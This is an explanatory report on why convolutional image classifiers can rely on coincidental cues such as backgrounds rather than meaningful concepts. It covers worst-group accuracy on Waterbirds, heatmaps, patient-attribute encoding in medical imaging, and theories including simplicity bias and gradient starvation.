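# Meaningful concepts and coincidental correlations in convolutional image classifiers

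## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and why its accuracy does not reveal its reasons

A convolutional neural network is a program that assigns a label, such as "bedroom" or "pelican", to an image by passing the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, adjusting them over thousands or millions of labelled images until the program's answers match the labels. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced the design in 1989, and early versions read handwritten digits. It came to dominate computer vision after 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, a contest with a thousand kinds of object, compared with 26.1% for the second-placed entry. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013)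 reports those figures and adds that there was still little insight into how such networks achieved them.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) wrote in *NeSyFOLD* that it remains unclear whether a network's predictions rest on "semantically meaningful patterns or mere coincidental correlations within the dataset". A network that labels bedrooms correctly may be responding to beds, or to a quirk of lighting that the bedroom photographs in one collection happen to share. Its correct answers can be the same in either case.

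### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of brightness values. A filter is a much smaller grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. Take a strip of image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right:

$$\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&8&8&9\\1&2&9&9&9\\0&1&8&9&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

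The network places the filter over the three leftmost columns, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adds the nine products. The right-hand column contributes 8 + 9 + 8 = 25, the left-hand column subtracts 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the middle column contributes 0, so the result is 23. Moving the filter one column to the right gives 21. Moving it one more column, where everything beneath it is bright, gives 1. This operation is called convolution, and the grid of results is the filter's feature map for this image. Its values are high where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right, and close to zero where the brightness is even. A change from bright to dark would give a negative number, which the network replaces with zero.

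*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG16, the running example here. Later work on explanation, including *NeSyFOLD*, has used the network heavily. VGG16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through thirteen convolutional layers, with 64 filters in each of the first two and 512 in each of the last six. Filters in the first layer slide over the image, while those in each later layer slide over the stack of feature maps from the layer before. A filter in the last convolutional layer therefore covers a 3 by 3 window in all 512 preceding maps at once and has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights.

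Pooling shrinks the maps between some of the layers. VGG16 divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each block, which halves the height and width. It does this five times, so the side length falls from 224 to 7. Stacking layers and pooling both widen the part of the image that can affect a single number. After two 3 by 3 layers in a row, each number depends on a 5 by 5 patch of the image, and after three, on a 7 by 7 patch. By VGG16's last convolutional layer, the patch is 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the picture. A filter in a late layer can therefore respond to a whole bed or to the wall behind it.

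Three further layers, in which every output draws on every input, turn the last feature maps into one score per class. A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, then

$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

Scores of 5 for bedroom, 3 for kitchen and 1 for bathroom become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and just under 2%, so the network's answer is "bedroom".

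### What training rewards, and what "black box" means

Training compares these probabilities with the labels. For each image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.14 if the picture shows a bedroom and 2.1 if it shows a kitchen. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the loss back to the first filters, calculates the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Simonyan and Zisserman did this 370,000 times, in batches of 256 images, over two to three weeks on four graphics processors. They also penalised large weights and randomly switched off some units in the later layers, but neither measure directs the network towards concepts such as beds or beaks.

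So a filter has no obligation to match a concept, meaning a visual property that a person can name and recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make the point formally. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to average zero, with the label $y$ written as +1 or −1. The feature is useful to degree $\rho$ if

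$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

that is, if it tends to be positive when the label is positive and negative when the label is negative. In their model of training this correlation is the only property of a feature that affects the loss. "Has a tail" and some faint pattern across the whole picture are on an equal footing if they predict equally well.

Filters in the last convolutional layer of a trained network often respond to objects or parts of objects, as Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) note in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Researchers have observed this tendency, but training does not guarantee it. The same paper warns that the concepts a network learns may separate the classes in its training set but fail on pictures from another source, taken at another angle or in different weather.

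Nothing in such a network is hidden, although people call it a black box. Simonyan and Zisserman released their best models to the public, so anyone can print out all 138 million weights of VGG16, but the numbers come with no meaning attached. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trace the difficulty to the features just before the final layer. These features carry no semantic information, so nobody can simply look up whether, say, a patient's race was used in a diagnosis.

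### Core cues, spurious cues and the Waterbirds test

A cue is any pattern in an image that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could name it. A core cue is related to what the label means, so it still predicts the label in images from other sources. For example, the shape of a pelican's bill is a core cue for "pelican". A spurious cue predicts the label only because of how the images were collected, and a network that relies on one is using a shortcut.

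Telling a meaningful concept from a coincidental correlation takes knowledge that the images do not contain. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as input features that encode the output but have "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data for the task. Their example is a hospital's tag in the corner of a hand X-ray, in a task where the network must estimate the patient's stage of growth. If every scan of a young child carries the tag, the tag predicts the label perfectly. Recognizing that the tag has no bearing on bone age requires knowing how hospitals work, and Adebayo and colleagues state that domain expertise must ultimately settle whether a signal is spurious.

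Statisticians define a spurious correlation more precisely, as one that is not causal. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) starts from this definition, under which two variables appear related only by coincidence or through some outside variable. Few researchers in the field use it, however. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. The concern was correlations that fail on new data in about 44% of the papers, correlations irrelevant to the task in 36%, harm in 28%, and cues that a human would not use in 18% (a paper could fall under several headings). Non-causal correlations can also be useful. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so brightness predicts the tide quite well without causing it.

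Relevance also depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. The angler counts as background only because the thousand permitted labels do not include "angler". This report defines a spurious cue as one whose predictive power comes from how the images were gathered. That definition is close to the complaint about new data and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide which new data matter.

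Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they deliberately made the background a spurious cue. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images.

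A rule that uses only the background and ignores the bird is right on 95% of images mixed in these proportions, but wrong on every waterbird in a forest. Average accuracy hides this failure because the group is so small that getting all of it wrong lowers the average by little more than one percentage point. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious cue the model handles worst, reveals it. Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on test images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. They used ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network than VGG16. The table gives their results for three versions of ordinary training, which aims only for a low average loss.

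| Training of the network | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the training images perfectly | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the images | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The average accuracies lie within four points of one another, while the worst-group accuracies span more than fifty. Judged by the average alone, the background-only rule, at 95%, would beat the network in the bottom row. Accuracy on the training images does not reveal this failure either. The network in the top row classified all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified four in ten new images from its worst group. The problem also occurs without pasted backgrounds. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, the same kind of training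 gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

To compute worst-group accuracy, researchers must already suspect that the classifier relies on a particular cue, such as the background, and must have test images labelled by that cue. They therefore cannot use it to check for cues that nobody has thought of.

### Heatmaps, and explanations of one prediction or of all

Looking inside the network seems the natural way to find unsuspected cues, and the most familiar tool for that is the heatmap, a picture that marks the pixels which most influenced one prediction. (Attribution map and saliency map are other names for it.) Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a version that needs only calculus. Take an image $I_0$ and the score $S_c$ of the class in question, before the softmax. Hold the weights fixed and treat the pixel values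 as the variables. Backpropagation then gives, in a single pass, the derivative

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

which has one entry for every pixel and colour channel: the rate at which the score would change if that one value changed slightly. A pixel whose red, green and blue values have derivatives of 0.01, −0.04 and 0.02 gets the largest of these in size, 0.04, as its heat. Doing this for all pixels gives the map.

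The justification is that, close to $I_0$, the score behaves like a weighted sum of the pixel values with $w$ as the weights. This approximation is local, so the derivative at the original photograph need not predict the effect of a large change, such as replacing a lake with a forest. Zeiler and Fergus tested large changes directly. They covered one part of the image, ran the network again, recorded how the output changed, and then moved the cover to the next part. Both methods show which places in the image matter to the output. If the map highlights a bird's wing, it does not show whether colour, texture or outline made the difference, and the viewer has to supply that interpretation.

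A heatmap is a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all images. Simonyan and colleagues also made an early attempt at a global explanation. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximise the score for one class, minus a penalty on extreme pixel values. The result is a synthetic picture that represents the class rather than any particular photograph. *NeSyFOLD* extracts a more readable global explanation, a rule-set made up of an ordered list of if-then rules that reproduces the network's classifications.

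The difference matters to anyone looking for shortcuts. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a person using heatmaps inspects them one image at a time and forms a hypothesis about the model from the collection. To find a tag this way, the person has to open an image that contains it, request the heatmap for the class associated with the tag, and notice that the tag is highlighted.

### Naming a cue, trusting it and finding it in use

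The distinction between meaningful and coincidental patterns combines three questions with separate answers: whether a person can name the cue, whether the cue still predicts the class outside the training data, and whether the network uses it.

A feature can be a meaningful concept and still be spurious, though it is easy to confuse spurious features with meaningless ones. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, defines spurious correlations as features that correlate with the target but have no semantic meaning. Its example is the old story of an army's tank detector that had picked up on the weather, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on different days. But blue sky is a meaningful concept, and so is snow, which led a classifier to call a husky a wolf in a well-known demonstration.

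Cues that people have no name for can still be reliable. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by taking ordinary photographs, picking a new class for each at random, and altering the pixels just enough for an existing network to assign the new class, which then became the photograph's label. To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images reached good accuracy on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that do go with those classes in real pictures. Some alterations exploit no feature of the data, only a blind spot in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out these cases, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for, but useful cues that people cannot see still exist. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle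 of Induction* (2020) is a philosophical treatment of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

Those test photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the experiment is weak evidence about images from elsewhere. There is better evidence in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, in which a team of clinicians trained a model on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye to predict the patient's sex. Clinicians know of no distinct feature that separates male from female retinas, but the model was right 86.5% of the time on held-out images from the same source and 78.6% of the time on 252 images from a specialist eye hospital. Some of what the model learned about the retina therefore also applies to images from elsewhere. The drop in accuracy was concentrated in patients with disease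 at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's race from X-rays and that this ability holds across datasets. They then tested whether known features, such as breast density, could explain it. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On mammograms, the image model scored 0.81, while breast density scored 0.54 alone and 0.61 combined with age. On chest X-rays, body-mass index alone scored 0.55. These features therefore do not explain the networks' performance. A cue that works at two hospitals may still be spurious, because both may share a quirk of equipment or procedure. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the label,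 so one that reliably indicates race may still be spurious for diagnosing pneumonia.

Finding information inside a network does not show that the output depends on it. In a common test, researchers freeze a network trained to detect disease, remove its final layer, and train a new final layer to predict something else, such as race. If the new layer predicts race well, the network's features contain information about race. But as Glocker and colleagues explain, the new layer puts its own weights on those features, and the original layer may have combined them in a way that makes race irrelevant to the diagnosis.

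Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays to measure both how well a network's features encode patient attributes and how much a classifier relies on them. They took the internal features of six pretrained networks, some convolutional and some not, and trained a simple linear classifier on them to detect findings such as fluid around the lungs. Then they subtracted the part of the features that tracked a given attribute, retrained the classifier, and recorded the loss in AUROC. Sex was the easiest attribute to read from the features, at 0.942, yet removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes they tested. The subtraction removes only linear traces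 (a more flexible model could still recover sex from what remained), so the result applies more to simple classifiers added to frozen networks than to networks trained from end to end. It still casts some doubt on work such as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which reports that encoding such attributes leads to unequal performance between groups of patients. In Kim and colleagues' data, a network's dependence on race did not track the size of its racial performance gap.

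A more direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues use this idea to define a spurious score. They take images that lack the hospital tag and that the model does not assign to the class associated with the tag, add the tag to each, and measure the share that the model then assigns to that class. They treat a model as relying on the tag if the share exceeds 0.85, and as not relying on it if the share stays below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested. Computing the score does not require access to the model's weights or interpreting its filters, but it does require a cue that someone has already thought of and knows how to add to an image.

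## Theory: why training picks up coincidental cues

Relying on a spurious cue can be the best strategy on the images a network learns from. Suppose cows and camels are two equally common classes, and each photograph has only two cues. The animal's shape is the core cue and points to the correct label in 90% of the images. In the others, an awkward pose or a bad angle makes one animal look like the other. The background, grass or sand, points to the correct label in 95%. Within each class the cues are independent, so a cow in an awkward pose is no more likely than any other cow to be standing on sand.

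Bayes' rule turns each cue into a number, its log-odds, and the evidence for "cow" over "camel" is the sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid\text{shape, background})}{P(\text{camel}\mid\text{shape, background})}=\pm\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\;\pm\;\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\pm 2.20\pm 2.94$$

Each sign is plus when that cue points to "cow" and minus when it points to "camel". A cow shape on sand gives 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the best answer is "camel", which is right for about 68% of such images. The cues conflict in 14% of the images, and the background outweighs the shape in all of them. The best possible classifier therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only the background.

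| Rule | Images like the training set | Background always misleads | Background unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible on the training set | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Shape alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who had only images from this collection would reject the shape rule, since it makes twice as many mistakes as the background rule. The average training loss is also lower for a network that uses only the background (0.20) than for one that uses only the shape (0.33). A network that weighs both cues correctly has an average loss of 0.12.

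A better core cue does not always solve the problem. If the shape is right 98% of the time, its log-odds rise to 3.89, enough to outweigh the background. But two independent spurious cues that are each right only 88% of the time contribute 1.99 each, and together they outweigh the shape. In a related result for regression with many inputs, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious cue and its loss on new data from the same source, so relying on the cue can improve performance on that data.

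All of this assumes that the core cue is imperfect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) that networks also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label. To explain those cases, theorists have studied how training reaches its solution.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple classifiers. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by treating the cue as a position along a line and counting the cuts needed to separate the classes as accurately as the cue allows. Fewer cuts mean a simpler cue. If all the cows lie to the left of some point and all the camels to the right, one cut separates them. If cows and camels alternate in five bands, separating them takes four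 cuts.

Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The data contain a one-cut cue and a two-cut cue, each of which perfectly predicts the label, along with many inputs that are pure noise. After training, the one-cut cue has a large weight, while the weights on the two-cut cue have barely moved from their random starting values. This happens even if the one-cut cue separates the classes by a much narrower gap, so that relying on it makes the classifier easier to fool with a small disturbance. The proof assumes that the random starting weights are small and that the number of examples is at least proportional to the square of the number of inputs.

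Shah and colleagues trained convolutional networks, including ResNet50, on images that each had a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. In one class the digit was always a zero and the photograph a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the photograph a truck. To find out which half a network used, they replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the photographs left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits reduced performance to chance. The photographs were not too difficult to classify, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

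In another test on synthetic data, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed that cue from the data. The networks had used the less reliable cue because it was simpler, unlike in the cow example, where the background prevails because it is more reliable.

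Simplicity bias explains shortcuts only if spurious cues are usually simpler than core cues, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize. The origin of the bias is also unclear. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a rival account in which even networks with random, untrained weights show the bias, because of properties of common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On that view, changing the training procedure would not remove the source of the bias.

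Networks can still learn the complex cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that trains a network, finds the dominant directions in its weights, and trains again with those directions blocked. In a test case with extreme simplicity bias, training picked up the more complex features in later rounds.

### Gradient starvation

One reason why an early cue can keep out a later one lies in the arithmetic of the loss. With two classes, write the label as $y=\pm1$ and the network's score as $f$. The margin $m=yf$ is positive when the answer is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the strength with which an image pulls on the weights is proportional to

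$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero. Once the background alone has raised the margin to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The image then has almost no effect on any weight, including those that could come to detect the cow.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition and a theorem. (The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.) Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the data and $z_2^*$ the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

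$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

Making the background more vivid would weaken the trained network's response to the shape, even though the shape has not changed. According to the theorem, this happens whenever the first feature is stronger than the second and the two are coupled, meaning roughly that they occur in the same examples. The proof covers two classes and two slightly coupled features, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights throughout training.

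The paper illustrates the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. If no straight line can separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. If a slight shift of the crescents makes a straight line possible, the network learns to use only the horizontal position. Longer training, a penalty on large weights and a different optimisation method all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large scores restored it, which supports the explanation, because keeping the scores small keeps the gradients from vanishing. Starvation can also be useful when new images share the dominant feature, because it prevents the network from fitting weaker features that would only add errors.

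### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for reasons that networks rely on spurious cues even when the task is as easy as possible. In their tasks, the core cue fully determines the label, and a linear boundary on that cue separates the classes. The spurious cue takes only two values, matches the label in only a fraction $p$ of the training images, and is independent of the core cue within each class. It is also a separate input, so the network does not have to disentangle it from anything else.

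These conditions remove the problem in a simple case. If gradient descent runs long enough, it approaches the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training image a margin of at least 1. When every training image is one of four points (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass, camel on sand), this classifier puts no weight on the background, however rare the exceptions are.

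Real images differ from the four points because cows vary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate two classes by their core features grow with the number of images, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify every training image by its core features, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for the exceptions alone, such as cows on sand. The exceptions are few, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller. The cheapest solution overall is then to use the background for most images and small core weights for the exceptions. This gap in size is the geometric skew. With $r=\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the weight on the spurious cue satisfies

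$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.6, so an image that had a margin of 1 gets the wrong label. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and a reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22.

Even without a geometric skew, a statistical skew can arise if training stops too early. In the first steps, all images contribute about equally to the gradient, so the weight on the background moves in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.9 when the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of the images. Later steps should remove this weight, but by then the gradients are small. The ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving the ratio requires squaring the training time,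 for example from a thousand units to a million. The upper bound on the ratio also grows with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds from the cow example.

To isolate the statistical skew, the researchers made two copies of every image, one with a matching spurious cue and one with a contrary cue, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, yet both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on colour photographs relied more on the spurious cue. The theorems also show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the cue when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend that conclusion to deep networks on real photographs, where they expect many other kinds of failure.

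### Large networks and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that giving more weight to training images that go against the coincidental correlation works for small models but fails for large ones. They weighted the loss so that each combination of label and spurious cue counted equally, and varied the size of the model. On the CelebA portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. In a similar test on the Waterbirds images, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training image.

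A small model cannot fit the heavily weighted exceptions while following the spurious cue, so training pushes it towards the core cue. A large model can follow the spurious cue and memorise the exceptions by using details that do not carry over to new images. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training large models favours solutions with less to memorise. In a thousand of the cow and camel photographs, the background rule leaves 50 exceptions to memorise, compared with 100 for the shape rule.

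On this account, increasing model size should do harm only when few examples go against the spurious cue and that cue is informative compared with the core cue. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this prediction. When 90% of the examples followed the spurious cue and the core cue was much noisier, the worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. Replacing the spurious cue with noise removed the harm, as did making the groups equal in size. The researchers also analysed the effect mathematically, but only for a linear model.

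### When the core cue catches up

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) suggest that a cue learned first does not always prevent a network from learning others later. They drop the assumption that the network behaves linearly. Their network has one hidden layer and trains on small random batches, as is usual in practice. The label depends on whether two inputs have opposite signs, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

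Early in training, the weights for both cues grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push. As the margins grow, the gradients shrink and learning of the core cue stalls, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even when there is enough training data to learn the core cue without the shortcut present.

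If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the outcome can change. The shortcut strengthens until the pull of the many ordinary examples balances the pull of the few exceptions:

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}}=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \gamma=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin that the shortcut provides. With 5% exceptions it settles at 2.94, which is again the log-odds of the background in the cow example. The exceptions still influence training, and the core cue can now grow. In an idealised model of a single neuron, the core cue's growth rate is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma$, which is 0.28 with 5% exceptions but 0.014 with 0.1%. The evidence for full networks comes from simulations. The core cue remained suppressed in a run with 10% exceptions. In runs with a larger share, several neurons began to detect it after about 500 steps, while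 others continued to respond to the shortcut.

Strength matters as well as frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for very wide networks, that training learns the spurious cue faster at the start if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

where $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and core cues and $\alpha$ reflects how often the spurious cue accompanies the label. If that is 95% of the time, the spurious cue has the advantage once it is about 11% stronger than the core cue.

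*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and corrections for the images where it fails. For example, a perfect rule based on shape might take 1,000 bits more to write down than a rule based on background that fails in 5% of images. Correcting the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the shape rule gives the shorter description once there are more than about 3,500 images. If the background rule fails in only 0.1% of images, the threshold is about 88,000. In tests on partly artificial data, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order that this theory predicts. The theory need not conflict with the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which networks stayed with a 95% cue. Those networks had enough data to learn the complex cues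 alone, but that may not have been enough to make training switch to them.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) prove that, in a game-theoretic model of training, a network trained on all images at once ends up using the shortcut, while one trained on small random batches ends up using the core cue. Each training image is a player with two strategies. One pushes the weights towards a part of the network that detects the core cue, the other towards a part that detects the shortcut, and whichever reduces the loss more becomes more common. The proof assumes that the two parts already exist as separate subnetworks and that each image has exactly one cue of each kind.

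Their experimental support is modest. A fully connected network learned to sort coloured digits into low and high, with colour matching the label in 90% of the images. Test accuracy was 97.10% with the full batch and 98.06% with small batches, on images in which colour was still a useful guide. The gradients for individual images grouped by colour with the full batch and by digit with small batches. But random batches are not enough to prevent shortcuts, since both Shah and colleagues and LaBonte and Muthukumar found them in networks trained on batches. Li and colleagues' measurements of variance may be more useful, because their analysis links early learning to whatever varies most in the raw images. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the pixels and digit class for 17%.

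### When two cues always coincide

In most of the cases so far, some images break the spurious pattern, and a network could learn from them. The paired digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues used had no such exceptions. Suppose the animal images have none either, so every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Write the shape as $c$ and the background as $b$, each +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let the score be $w_c c+w_b b$. Since $c=b$ in every image, only the sum $w_c+w_b$ affects the score. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape and one with weights (0, 1) uses only the background, but their scores and losses are identical on every image in the collection. No calculation on those images can therefore show which classifier will recognise a cow on a beach.

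More photographs from the same source would not help. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when models perform equally well in training but differently in use. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) similarly argues that observational data can be insufficient to distinguish an input's statistical association with an outcome from the effect of deliberately changing that input, and that the loss used to train language models gives identical gradients for both.

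Exceptions make it possible to distinguish the two cues, but not to tell which one is core. In the original cow example, the cues conflict in 14% of the images, and anyone who judged by those images would choose the background. A second collection helps if the relation between background and label is different there. If the shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both collections, while the background drops from 95% to 60%, the shape is the better candidate for a core cue.

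Nagarajan and colleagues build this idea into their definition. They start with a set of possible environments and find the classifier whose worst performance across the set is best. The features this classifier uses are the core features, and all others are spurious. However, someone has to choose the set. If it contains only farms and zoos with the same backgrounds, grass may count as core, but adding a single beach would make grass spurious. A person who knows that cows can stand on beaches can include a beach without having a photograph of a cow on one.

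### Rare cues and cues without names

A network can learn a spurious cue from very few training images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in one corner or a layer of random noise, to a few training images of one class in each of three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and measured how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, this happened markedly more often after only one to three training images had been marked, for all three datasets and both reported classes. The networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small ones.

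Such a rare pattern hardly affects the average loss, so the calculation for cows and camels does not explain why training picks it up. Backpropagation partly explains it. In the handwritten digits, the corner pixels are normally black, with a value of zero, and a zero-valued pixel gives no gradient to its first-layer weights. A few marked images can raise those weights, and none of the other 60,000 lowers them again. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a penalty on large weights, which steadily shrinks all weights, reduces the effect.

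Adding random noise to the training images also reduced it. But Li and colleagues found that noise on their coloured digits strengthened the reliance on colour. The results may differ because noise obscures a pattern seen in three images, but obscures a digit's outline more than its colour.

Testing on ordinary images reveals little about whether a classifier has picked up a coincidental cue. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy barely changed on unmarked images but fell sharply on marked ones. They also cite a face classifier whose training set included one picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier assigned a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

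The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can also learn from patterns that people cannot see, and such patterns can be spurious too. Nagarajan and colleagues found one such spurious cue after tinting photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few greenish, with no relation between tint and animal. When they tinted all the test images green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. A person comparing the cats with the dogs would have had no reason to suspect colour, because the tints were evenly distributed between them.

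### From simplified models to trained networks

Nearly all of these proofs assume that each cue has its own input. In a photograph of a cow on grass, a single filter may respond to both the cow and the grass. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that this matters by adding a line to one colour channel of every training image and making the line brighter at test time. A ResNet lost at least 27 percentage points of accuracy, although the line had been unrelated to the labels in training. Their conditions for an easy task exclude such entangled cues, so guarantees based on those conditions do not apply to ordinary photographs.

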